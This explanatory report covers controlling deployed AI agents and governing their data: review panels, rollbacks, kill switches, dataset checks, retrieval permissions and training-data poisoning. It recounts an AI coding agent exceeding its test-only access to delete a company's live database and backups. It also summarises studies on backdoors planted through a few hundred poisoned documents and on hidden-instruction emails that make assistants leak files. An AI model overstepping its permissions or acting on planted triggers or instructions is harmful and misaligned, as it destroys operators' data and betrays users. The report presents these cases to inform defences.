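| Who checks the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel using a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A panel of different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel approved about two of the 600 unsafe proposals. It took a median of 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones.

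Some of the improvement may have come from better models, since the single-model panel used a compact model while the mixed panel could draw on two frontier models. The roles also mattered. Unsafe approvals rose to 14.8% when He and Yu replaced them with generic ones. The models also have to make different mistakes. In a simulation where their errors coincided completely, the mixed panel approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

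These results come from scenarios that He and Yu generated from templates, so they don't give an error rate for a real company. The panel could also create a lot of work for people. If 100 of 10,000 proposed changes are unsafe, it would reject nearly all of those along with about 307 safe ones, and three quarters of its rejections would be mistakes. He and Yu did not test how accurately human reviewers judge the same changes.

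### Restoring data and offsetting what cannot be undone

A *snapshot* is a copy of a system's data at one moment, and a *rollback* returns the system to that copy. Suppose a company takes a snapshot every hour, and an agent corrupts its customer database at 10:50. Going back to the 10:00 snapshot removes the damage but loses 50 minutes of genuine orders. If the database keeps a log of changes, engineers can reapply the genuine ones after the rollback, although this becomes difficult when staff have already acted on the agent's false entries. The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete the snapshots. Staff should also practise restoring snapshots, because some are incomplete.

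A rollback changes only the systems the snapshot covers. If the company restores its accounts to their state at 10:00, the misread invoice appears unpaid even though the supplier already has the money. An agent that reads the restored accounts may then pay the invoice again. Somebody has to compare the accounts with the bank statement before the agent restarts.

When the earlier state cannot be restored, software can offset the effect of an action with a new one, called a *compensating action*. An agent that handles an order might reserve an item, charge the customer's card and book a courier. If the courier booking fails, the software refunds the card and then releases the item, undoing the steps in reverse order. A refund can fail too, so the software has to record which steps it has undone and retry the others. Designers put any step that has no compensating action at the end. The confirmation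 email goes out last because its effect cannot be undone once the customer has read it.

Compensating for an agent's action often doesn't fully undo it. A refund does not repay the overdraft fee that the wrong charge caused, and no later action makes published medical records secret again. Actions with effects like these need approval beforehand, because even a good recovery plan can't fully reverse them.

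### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because nothing automatically stopped a faulty trading program. The program did not use AI, but it acted on its own and much faster than its operators could. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

When Knight updated the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, a technician missed one, which still contained code the firm had stopped using in 2003. That code had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting elsewhere without retesting the code. On 1 August 2012, the eighth server received 212 customer orders that triggered the old code, which kept trading after each order had been filled. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million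 trades and left Knight with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion.

Knight had installed the update in stages over several days, but this did not reveal the error because the orders that triggered the old code did not arrive until 1 August. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. When the losses began, the firm had no procedure for halting the program. Its engineers rolled back the update on the seven servers where it worked, which made matters worse because the old code on those servers then began trading as well.

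Comparing the orders entering the program with those leaving it would have been the most useful protection, because it could have stopped the trading as soon as the first order was overfilled. A limit on positions would have been nearly as good. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit could have stopped the program almost at once. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. A circuit breaker that counted failed trades would not have helped, because the trades succeeded.

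Knight could not reverse the trades by restoring a snapshot, because other people now owned the shares or the money. It had to close its positions in the market, and this compensating action accounts for the loss. The firm also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to SEC (2013).

### The PocketOS deletion, 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car-rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single command from the agent to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleted both the database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes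 company database in nine seconds*.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the agent was supposed to work only in a test environment but reached the live one with an access token whose permissions were too broad. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's interface let one command erase a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

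A person with a kill switch would have had only nine seconds to use it. Rate and spending limits would not have helped, because the agent needed just one command. A token restricted to the test environment would have prevented the deletion. If Railway had required someone other than the agent to confirm it, that person could have refused. Letting the agent confirm the deletion itself would have offered much less protection.

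Even if every other protection had failed, the deletion would have been far less serious with either backups on a separate volume that the token could not reach or a delay between the command and the erasure. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand, but Railway recovered the data, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database (2026). A company cannot count on its cloud provider being able to do this.

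### What the cyber agencies recommend

In their May 2026 guidance, the six agencies ask operators to make agents fail-safe by default, so that an agent stops and refers the matter to a person when the situation is uncertain. This is sensible, but it relies on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. An agent that is confidently wrong will carry on, just as a language model will answer a question it should decline. The agencies also recommend triggers that do not depend on the agent's judgement, including rules that automatically reduce its permissions after unexpected behaviour and constraints that it cannot override.

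The agencies ask developers to keep earlier versions of an agent so operators can return to one known to work. This repairs the agent's behaviour, but operators still have to restore the data the faulty version changed. The agencies also recommend graceful degradation for agents.

Operators should increase an agent's independence gradually and reduce it after failures. An invoice agent might spend a month drafting payments for a person to send, then send small ones to known suppliers, and only later pay new suppliers. But a month without errors is weak evidence about rare failures. For now, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data.

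The NCSC's interim advice goes further on how to stop an agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC published the advice on 20 August and said operators should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. It warned that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that operators may also need to restrict its network access and cut its connection to the model. These measures still do not deal with the queue in the payment example. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are available to intervene, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

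Someone also needs the authority to stop the agent. The NCSC had already advised organisations in May to decide before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Neither set of advice includes measurements of how much harm each control prevents, so an operator with a limited budget has little help in choosing between controls.

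### When the stop does the damage

An emergency stop can cause more harm than the fault. If a hospital shuts down all its agents because one has sent wrong appointment letters, it may also lose the agents that order medicines and assign beds. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, published after the UK government rejected a proposed kill-switch law, makes this objection to company-wide shutdowns. Its author, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, notes that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, and recommends revoking one agent's access to one system while everything else continues.

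A narrow stop is also likely to be faster, because people hesitate less to use it. Suppose a faulty agent causes $5,000 of damage a minute, and stopping every agent would cost the company $40,000 an hour. If managers take 20 minutes to agree on the full stop, the agent does $100,000 of damage in the meantime. A clerk allowed to block that one agent could act within a minute and limit the damage to about $5,000.

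But a narrow stop requires staff to know which agent is at fault. At Knight, the account that held the unwanted shares combined positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Each minute of searching cost the firm about $10 million on average. An operator therefore also needs wider stops, such as blocking all outgoing payments while still letting agents read data and draft letters. It also needs a time limit after which staff use the wider stop even if they have not found the cause.

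The operator also has to test each stop on the real chain of systems. In the payment example, the agent could queue a one-cent payment to another company account, and the accountant could then trigger the stop. If the cent still arrives, the stop did not block the queued payment.

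## What does data governance involve from collection to deletion?

Stopping an agent or restoring a database limits the harm after something has gone wrong. Data governance can help people catch some errors before a model is in use and trace the others to their source. For example, the hospital that bought a new type of scanner needs a new dataset before it can use its model on the new scans. Errors can enter that dataset at any stage from planning to deletion.

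### Ten steps and who can block a release

*Data requirements under the EU AI Act* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, divides data management into six steps, from specifying the data to decommissioning them. The table divides the work into smaller steps and applies them to the hospital. The roles in the last column are suggestions.

| Step | Error that can enter | Check | Record | Who can block release |
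|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and permission | The target is a poor stand-in for what matters, or patients did not agree to this use | Compare the target with the decision it will inform; review consent and contracts | Intended and excluded uses | Clinical lead, privacy officer |
| Collection | A group of patients is missing | Compare the dataset with the hospital's actual patients | Sampling plan and dates | Clinical lead |
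| Provenance | Nobody knows where some files came from | Trace a random sample back to its source | Source, licence and later changes | Data manager |
| Labelling | Experts disagree, or share a mistake | Label a sample twice; compare with biopsies | Labelling guide and agreement score | Lead radiologist |
| Cleaning | Staff remove valid but unusual scans | Compare removed scans with kept ones | List of removals and reasons | Lead radiologist |
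| Splitting | The same patient is in the training and test sets | Search for shared patients and near-copies | List of cases in each set | Independent tester |
| Versioning | The tested dataset is not the approved one | Compare file fingerprints | Version number and signed changes | Data manager |
| Release | The model fails for a subgroup | Compare each subgroup's error rate with a limit | Test report and operating limits | Safety officer |
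| Use | Incoming data differ from the tested data | Input checks and re-reading of samples | Logs | Safety officer, who can also suspend use |
| Deletion | Copies survive | Search indexes and backups for the deleted item | Date and scope of the deletion | Privacy officer |

The person who can block a release should be someone whose deadline does not depend on it. At the hospital, the lead radiologist needs the authority to hold back a model with unreliable labels even if the engineers have finished their work.

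### A health algorithm that predicted cost

An error in a dataset's purpose can pass every later check. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at a large academic hospital. The figures here come from the full paper, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

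The programme was for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, and it did not use race as an input. However, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

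To measure the effect of the label, the team trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
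| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group but identified fewer of the most expensive patients. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

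Accounts of the study often quote a different result, a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black ones until the gap closed, so it does not measure the effect of a new label. All of these results describe who would be selected, not how patients' health would have changed.

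The algorithm would have passed a test of how accurately it predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the same point about conventional validity tests, which would have found cost to be reliable and well measured. The useful check is to ask at the design stage whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, a question included in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*. Developers can also test candidate labels early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of the three labels from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

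### Recording where the data came from

Once collection starts, the hospital needs a record of each scan's *provenance* (where it came from) and *lineage* (what people and programs did to it). *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, recommends keeping this record in a signed ledger that allows additions but no undetected changes. Each file gets a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that changes if the file does. Whoever revises the data signs the revision, and if the hospital keeps a cropped or resized image, it adds that image as a new entry.

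A hash can show that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but it cannot show whether a scan was labelled correctly. The record is most useful after someone discovers an error. If a clinic reports that one machine swapped left and right for two weeks in March, the hospital can use the record to find the affected scans and every model trained on them. Without it, the hospital might have to discard everything from that clinic.

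Developers who use other people's data often lack this information. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) examined the web pages of 100 popular datasets in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, first published in 2023. Very few pages contained more than half of the recommended information. Past uses of the data were described on 95% of pages, but only 2% named uses to avoid. Of the pages for datasets about people, 5% described consent. None of the 100 pages listed corrections or explained what happened to older versions.

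Website design made a large difference. Licence terms appeared for every dataset on OpenML and UCI, but for only 48% on Hugging Face. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that documentation was more complete for popular models and datasets, and less complete for datasets labelled by crowds of online workers. Both studies measured whether information was present, so a complete page could still contain errors.

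Requiring full control over every data source would be impractical. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out that many providers depend on third parties or poorly documented open data, and argue for demanding more evidence where the possible harm is greater. For the hospital, this could mean accepting an undocumented public dataset for early experiments but not for the final test.

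### Labels and cleaning

Simple percentages can make labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose two radiologists each mark 50 of 1,000 scans as suspicious, and they agree on 950 scans. Most of this 95% agreement comes from the many ordinary scans. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which here is 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%:

*κ* = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two radiologists agreed on only 25 of the 75 scans that at least one of them marked as suspicious, so the labelling guide probably needs revising.

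Labels can also be wrong when agreement is high, because both radiologists may make the same mistake, as with the mislabelled small tumours. Biopsy results can reveal such mistakes. A second reviewer can also miss errors. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), experts annotated 100 papers about datasets, and a second expert corrected each annotation. When the team rechecked 100 data points with the help of a language model, 26% were still wrong.

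Cleaning a dataset can remove the cases that matter most. Suppose the hospital discards blurred scans, which make up 2% of all scans but 15% of those from intensive care, where patients find it harder to lie still. The remaining scans are clearer, but the test now includes fewer of the sickest patients. Comparing the discarded scans with the rest would reveal this in a few minutes.

### Keeping the test separate

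Developers hold back part of the data, called the test set, to estimate how well the model will do on new cases. *Leakage* occurs when information from the test set reaches the training process, which usually makes the model look better than it is.

For example, the hospital might randomly assign 80% of its scans to training and 20% to testing. A patient with five scans then has a 67% chance of appearing in both sets, and the model can score well by recognising that patient's anatomy. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) calls this *subject leakage*. The hospital can prevent it by assigning all of a patient's scans to the same set.

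Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of several kinds of leakage on up to 2,047 tabular datasets by running each analysis with and without the leakage. The results are in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Mistake | Average rise in AUC |
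|---|---|
| Rescaling measurements using the whole dataset | 0.000 |
| Using test results to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Using test labels to turn categories into numbers | 0.021 |
| Ignoring time order, where the data really change over time | 0.023 |
| Choosing the best of 10 model configurations by test score | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of 10 random starting points | 0.045 |

Choosing a model by its test score inflated the result on 92% of datasets, while rescaling, which textbooks commonly warn about, hardly mattered. A rise of 0.04 could let a model with a true AUC of 0.85 pass at a hospital that requires 0.88. Part of the 0.040 rise is a real improvement, because the best of ten configurations is often a better model than one picked at random, as in the clean procedure. With more data, the gain from picking a lucky starting point had almost disappeared at 5,000 cases,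 but the gain from picking a configuration was still 0.039 at 10,000.

Copies of test cases in the training set inflated test scores most for models that can memorise individual cases. When 30% of the cases were duplicates, the inflation was 0.064 greater for decision trees than for logistic regression, a much simpler model.

It is unclear how far these numbers apply to images and text, but leakage occurs there too. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that up to 10% of images overlapped between training and evaluation data. This usually raised scores, but sometimes lowered them when the two copies had different labels. Data can also pass a narrow leakage check and still have leakage. The benchmark in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) covers rescaling, misuse of test labels and duplicates, but leaves out time order, patients who appear in both training and test data, and test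 material that was in a model's original training data.

### Good enough for what?

A dataset has good quality if it is fit for a stated use. Ten-year-old scans may be perfectly good for teaching a model where the lungs are, and useless for estimating how common a disease is today. The hospital therefore has to set its limits for this particular model, preferably before anyone sees the results. An invented release report might look like this:

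| Measure | What the hospital counts | Limit | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Scans with a scanner type, date and diagnosis | At least 98% | 99.1% | Pass |
| Label agreement | Kappa between two radiologists | At least 0.70 | 0.47 | Block; revise the guide and relabel |
| Duplication | Patients in both training and test sets | 0 | 12 | Block; split again |
| Timeliness | Test scans from the past year | At least 80% | 91% | Pass |
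| Representativeness | Test scans from the new scanner | At least 400 | 100 | Exclude the new scanner for now |

An average across the five measures would be misleading, because excellent completeness cannot make up for unreliable labels.

### Five per cent of 5,000 and five per cent of 100

The limit of 400 scans comes from a calculation about subgroups. Suppose the hospital corrects the labels and the split, then tests the model on 5,000 patients with one scan each. The model gets 250 wrong, an error rate of 5%. For a sample this large, the 95% interval is approximately

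*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 5% ± 0.6%

or 4.4% to 5.6%. If the hospital tolerates an error rate of at most 8%, the model passes comfortably.

Only 100 of the scans came from the new machine, and the model got five of those wrong. The error rate is again 5%, but the formula is unreliable with so few errors. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives an interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. The model's true error rate may therefore be lower on the new scanner than on the old one, or more than twice as high. The hospital can release the model for the old scanner and have radiologists read scans from the new one without it. If 400 scans from the new machine produced 20 errors, the interval would narrow to about 3.1% to 7.6%, and the hospital could extend the model's operating limits.

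The hospital excludes the new scanner because it does not yet know whether the model works there, and patients scanned on it miss out if the model would have helped them. For a disease that the hospital sees 30 times a year, collecting 400 cases would take more than 13 years. The hospital could pool cases with other hospitals, or let radiologists use the model as a second opinion while the evidence accumulates. Ignoring small subgroups would be worse, because a model that makes no errors on a group of 20 patients could still have a true error rate of almost 17% in that group.

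When developers check twenty subgroups using 95% intervals, one interval on average will miss the true rate, so a single bad result needs a repeat test before anyone draws a firm conclusion. The calculation also assumes correct labels, independent cases and a test set that nobody used to choose the model. Roth found that the usual method of calculating intervals from *cross-validation*, in which developers repeatedly divide the same data into training and test parts, produced "95%" intervals that contained the reference value only 55% of the time.

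### Data that arrive while the system runs

A deployed model continues to receive new data, which also need an owner and a record. The NSA asks developers to repeat verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and to protect this data as carefully as the original training data.

A sensor reading needs a time, a unit and a calibration date, because a correct temperature from an hour ago may be useless to a plant controller. A retrieved document needs a version, so that the hospital's assistant can identify which dosage guideline is in force if it finds both the old and the new one.

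An agent's memory is easier to overlook because the agent writes it. For example, the invoice agent might read an email saying that a supplier has a new bank account and store this as a fact. A month later, it pays the wrong account, and nobody remembers the email. Each memory entry should include its source and an expiry date, and the agent should check bank details against the supplier register before paying. Recording the source and expiry date also helps if someone sent the email to poison the memory.

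A patient who describes symptoms to a hospital's chatbot has not necessarily agreed to let the hospital train a model on the conversation. Logs often contain a second copy of this sensitive text. Bisconti and Galisai recommend logs that include inputs, outputs, the model version, the data sources consulted and any actions taken through tools. Investigators need this detail, but it also makes the logs valuable to a thief, so the logs need their own access rules and deletion date.

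### Why permissions must follow a document

Many companies connect a language model to their internal files through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A program searches an index of the files for passages related to a question, and the model uses them to write an answer. If the indexing program can read every file and copies the text without its access rights, an employee who cannot open the payroll folder can learn a colleague's salary by asking the assistant. Bryant and Resmerita, in *Foundational considerations in mitigating AI data risk*, warn of this kind of accidental exposure at companies that lack sensitivity labels and detailed access controls.

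It is safest to check permissions before a passage reaches the model. Filtering the answer afterwards is much weaker because the model can reword the same fact. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, tested a filter that blocked copied phrases. It eliminated long verbatim copying, but an attacker who could ask three questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a small model. Of the 118 studies they surveyed on protecting such systems, only 17.8% mainly measured whether protected content leaked.

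Checking only the permissions of the person who asks may not prevent leaks. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee, Alice, who has an AI assistant draft a reply to an email from Bob. The assistant can search files that Alice may read but Bob may not, so the reply may reveal their contents to him. Bob can cause this deliberately by hiding instructions in his email, and the attack can succeed even when a person reviews both messages. The paper would let the assistant use a document only if everyone in the exchange may read it. This is inconvenient when Alice wants to share something from her own files, because she has to give Bob access first.

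The same rule applies to *fine-tuning*, or further training on a company's own documents. Suppose all 500 employees can read 2,000 documents, and the 20 people in finance can read another 3,000. A model for the whole company may be trained only on the 2,000 shared documents, and only finance may use a model trained on all 5,000. Microsoft, where Bhatt and colleagues work, uses a version of this method in its Copilot Tuning product.

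Some developers use a language model to decide which users may see which information. In a test on synthetic roles, *ARBITER* (2025) enforced access rules with 85% accuracy, so about one decision in seven was wrong. Such a model could be useful as an extra check, but a fixed lookup of the document's permissions involves no guesswork.

A fixed lookup still depends on the permissions being right. If someone has shared the payroll folder with the whole company, the assistant will make those files much easier to find. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that a model can infer a secret from several harmless documents. For example, a travel booking, a meeting room reservation and a lawyer's invoice might together reveal a planned merger. Document permissions cannot prevent this when every employee is allowed to read each of the documents.

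For each retrieval, *AGL-1* (2026) recommends recording the query, the identity of the user or agent, the permission decision and its reason, and the source and version of each document. The NSA advises giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input, so a summary of a confidential report stays confidential.

### Deleting data and their copies

When a patient withdraws consent, deleting the original scan may leave copies in backups, logs and search indexes. RAG systems usually store each passage as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When told to delete an embedding, some databases only mark it so that searches skip it. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) showed that someone with access to the storage can still reconstruct text from these marked embeddings, and according to Liu and colleagues this remains possible until the operator rebuilds the index. The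 risk varies with the material, and on clinical notes the standard reconstruction method recovered almost nothing even from unprotected entries, though a better method might recover more.

*Ghost Vectors* proposes encrypting each user's entries with a separate key and destroying the key when the user asks for deletion. This works only if the key is stored apart from the database and nobody has kept a copy.

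Deletion also conflicts with the append-only ledger, which keeps every entry. NSA acknowledges that operators may need to remove old material from such a database. One solution is to store the scans elsewhere and use the ledger to record that a scan existed and when the hospital deleted it. A model trained on the scan may still retain some information from it, which is much harder to remove than a file.

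### When governance becomes paperwork

The main objection to these practices is that they produce forms nobody reads. Winata and colleagues give this some support, arguing that *datasheets*, the standard questionnaires about a dataset's origin and uses, describe data without measuring their quality, and that dataset users seldom consult them. At AI conferences, authors can give vague answers and reviewers often lack the time or tools to check them, so the requirement risks becoming a formality.

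The proposed remedy is a scoring guide that people or language models can apply to each dataset. This makes datasets easier to compare, but scoring can also become a formality if low scores have no consequences. The 26% of annotations that were still wrong after expert review came from applying this guide.

Data governance benefits from separating checks that can block a release from records that cannot. It is easy to answer yes to "Did you consider label quality?", but another person can verify the answer to "Is kappa at least 0.70?", and the hospital stops the release if the value is lower. Blocking checks also need occasional testing. If a check has approved 200 datasets in a row, either the data were excellent or the check does not work, and the hospital can find out by submitting a dataset with known duplicates.

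Some records are worth keeping even if they never block anything. The hospital needs provenance records to find the scans from the faulty machine, and a list of copies to fulfil a deletion request. Staff can test these records by picking a scan at random and trying to name every model trained on it. The hospital can probably stop filling in a form if no law requires it and nobody has used it for a release, an investigation or a deletion in two years.

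## How far does controlling the data prevent harmful model behaviour?

A hospital can check 5,000 scans one by one, but the developer of a large language model cannot do this for the hundreds of millions of documents the model learns from, most of which strangers wrote and posted on the web. Controls on that scale have to be automatic, and how well they work depends on the harm. Filtering out a subject before training works fairly well at keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model. Differential privacy protects individual records but somewhat lowers the model's quality. No data control yet reliably stops people from deliberately poisoning the training data.

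### A few hundred poisoned documents

Most poisoning experiments test a *backdoor*, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor usually passes them.

Earlier research on *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models received more text, normally about 20 *tokens* (words and pieces of words) per parameter.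 They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

The researchers trained 72 models, three for each combination of settings. The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

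An attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned documents is more worrying than one that needs a fixed percentage, because a percentage means more documents as the dataset grows. The table compares the two, using the 0.1% share from earlier experiments and the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
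| Documents needed if the attacker must control 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |
| Documents needed if a fixed number is enough | 250 | 250 |

If an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents rather than their percentage of the training data, a larger model's bigger dataset doesn't protect it, because the attacker doesn't have to plant more text. A bigger dataset also gives the attacker more places to put the documents and the developer more text to search.

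In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs designed to make an agent issue hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when these made up 49% of the data, but runs with about 1,000 or more often did.

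The number of poisoned examples needed therefore varies with the behaviour and the stage of training, so 250 is not a general threshold. An attack's success also depends on which examples are used. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), attacks with the same number of poisoned examples succeeded between 3% and 80% of the time, depending on the selection. A developer who tests a defence only against randomly chosen poisoned examples could badly underestimate the risk.

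### Does later training remove the poison?

Souly and colleagues' backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is mostly a nuisance. They did not test whether it would survive the *post-training* that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

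The poisoned agents retained the harmful behaviour. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command and did about as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of ordinary ability.

But 0.1% of this dataset is about 500,000 short documents. Another test used only 2,500, with a rarer trigger that was less effective to begin with. The 4-billion-parameter agent then issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for a matching model at the full dose. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run. So developers can't rely on clean post-training to remove a backdoor, but nobody has shown that a few hundred documents are enough to make a finished agent reliably dangerous.

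Poison that changes a model's opinions seems to fade more easily. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a 0.1% dose of poison raised the preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points before post-training, but only 2.6 points remained afterwards. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points. The larger model therefore retained less of the poison, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. Changed opinions may fade more easily than backdoors because clean post-training changes how a model answers ordinary questions but never activates a backdoor. Neither study tests this explanation.

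### How much planted text reaches the model

Poisoned text also has to get into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment planted on a public web page would do so. They simulated the process on stored pages and posted nothing on real websites. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the simulated comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality:

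0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, getting 250 documents into the dataset would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which the team considers feasible with automation. The estimated rate may be too high, since some websites block automated posting in ways that a stored page doesn't show. The filters removed most of the planted text, but they removed almost as large a share of ordinary comments, 7.2% of which passed. They judge writing quality, so a well-written false statement can pass.

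Specialised filters have had mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poisoned examples that read like ordinary training material. Most configurations detected none of them, and the best missed more than half. *TraceGuard* (2026) is a filter for data that combine media such as images and text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean ones. Three older filters caught between 7.4% and 46.9% on average.

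A training filter can work with a false-positive rate of 5.4% because it can discard whatever it flags, whereas that rate would be unworkable for a monitor whose alarms people have to read. Suppose a million examples include 1,000 poisoned ones. A filter as accurate as TraceGuard would remove 984 of those, along with about 54,000 clean examples. A developer could probably do without the clean examples unless they included most of the rare cases. An attacker would have to plant about 60 times as much poison to get the same amount through as without the filter. This assumes that the filter works equally well on poison designed to evade it.

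### False medical facts

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 tested data poisoning that needs no trigger. NYU Langone, the hospital system where lead researcher Eric Oermann works, says the team added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a widely used public training set. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, which quotes the study, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, using about 2,000 articles. Models trained on the altered data produced 4.8% more harmful content.

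The standard medical benchmarks did not identify the poisoned models. Such benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can answer exam questions, and a model can do well on those while repeating a false claim about one vaccine.

The proposed defence checks the model's output instead of the training data. It compares medical statements with a *knowledge graph*, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. An operator can use it without knowing whether or where the training data was poisoned. However, the database has to be correct and current, and the check must not flag too many harmless answers. If harmful answers are rare, most alarms could be false even when the check flags only a small share of harmless answers.

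Hu and colleagues also recommend defences that act after training. A poisoned agent has to issue a command before it can do damage, whatever the trigger, so a restricted account or a required approval can stop it. These measures also help when an agent reads malicious instructions while working.

### Keeping a model ignorant of a dangerous subject

Filtering should work better against hazardous knowledge than against poisoned data, because technical subjects use recognisable vocabulary and a few missed documents are unlikely to give a model expert-level knowledge.

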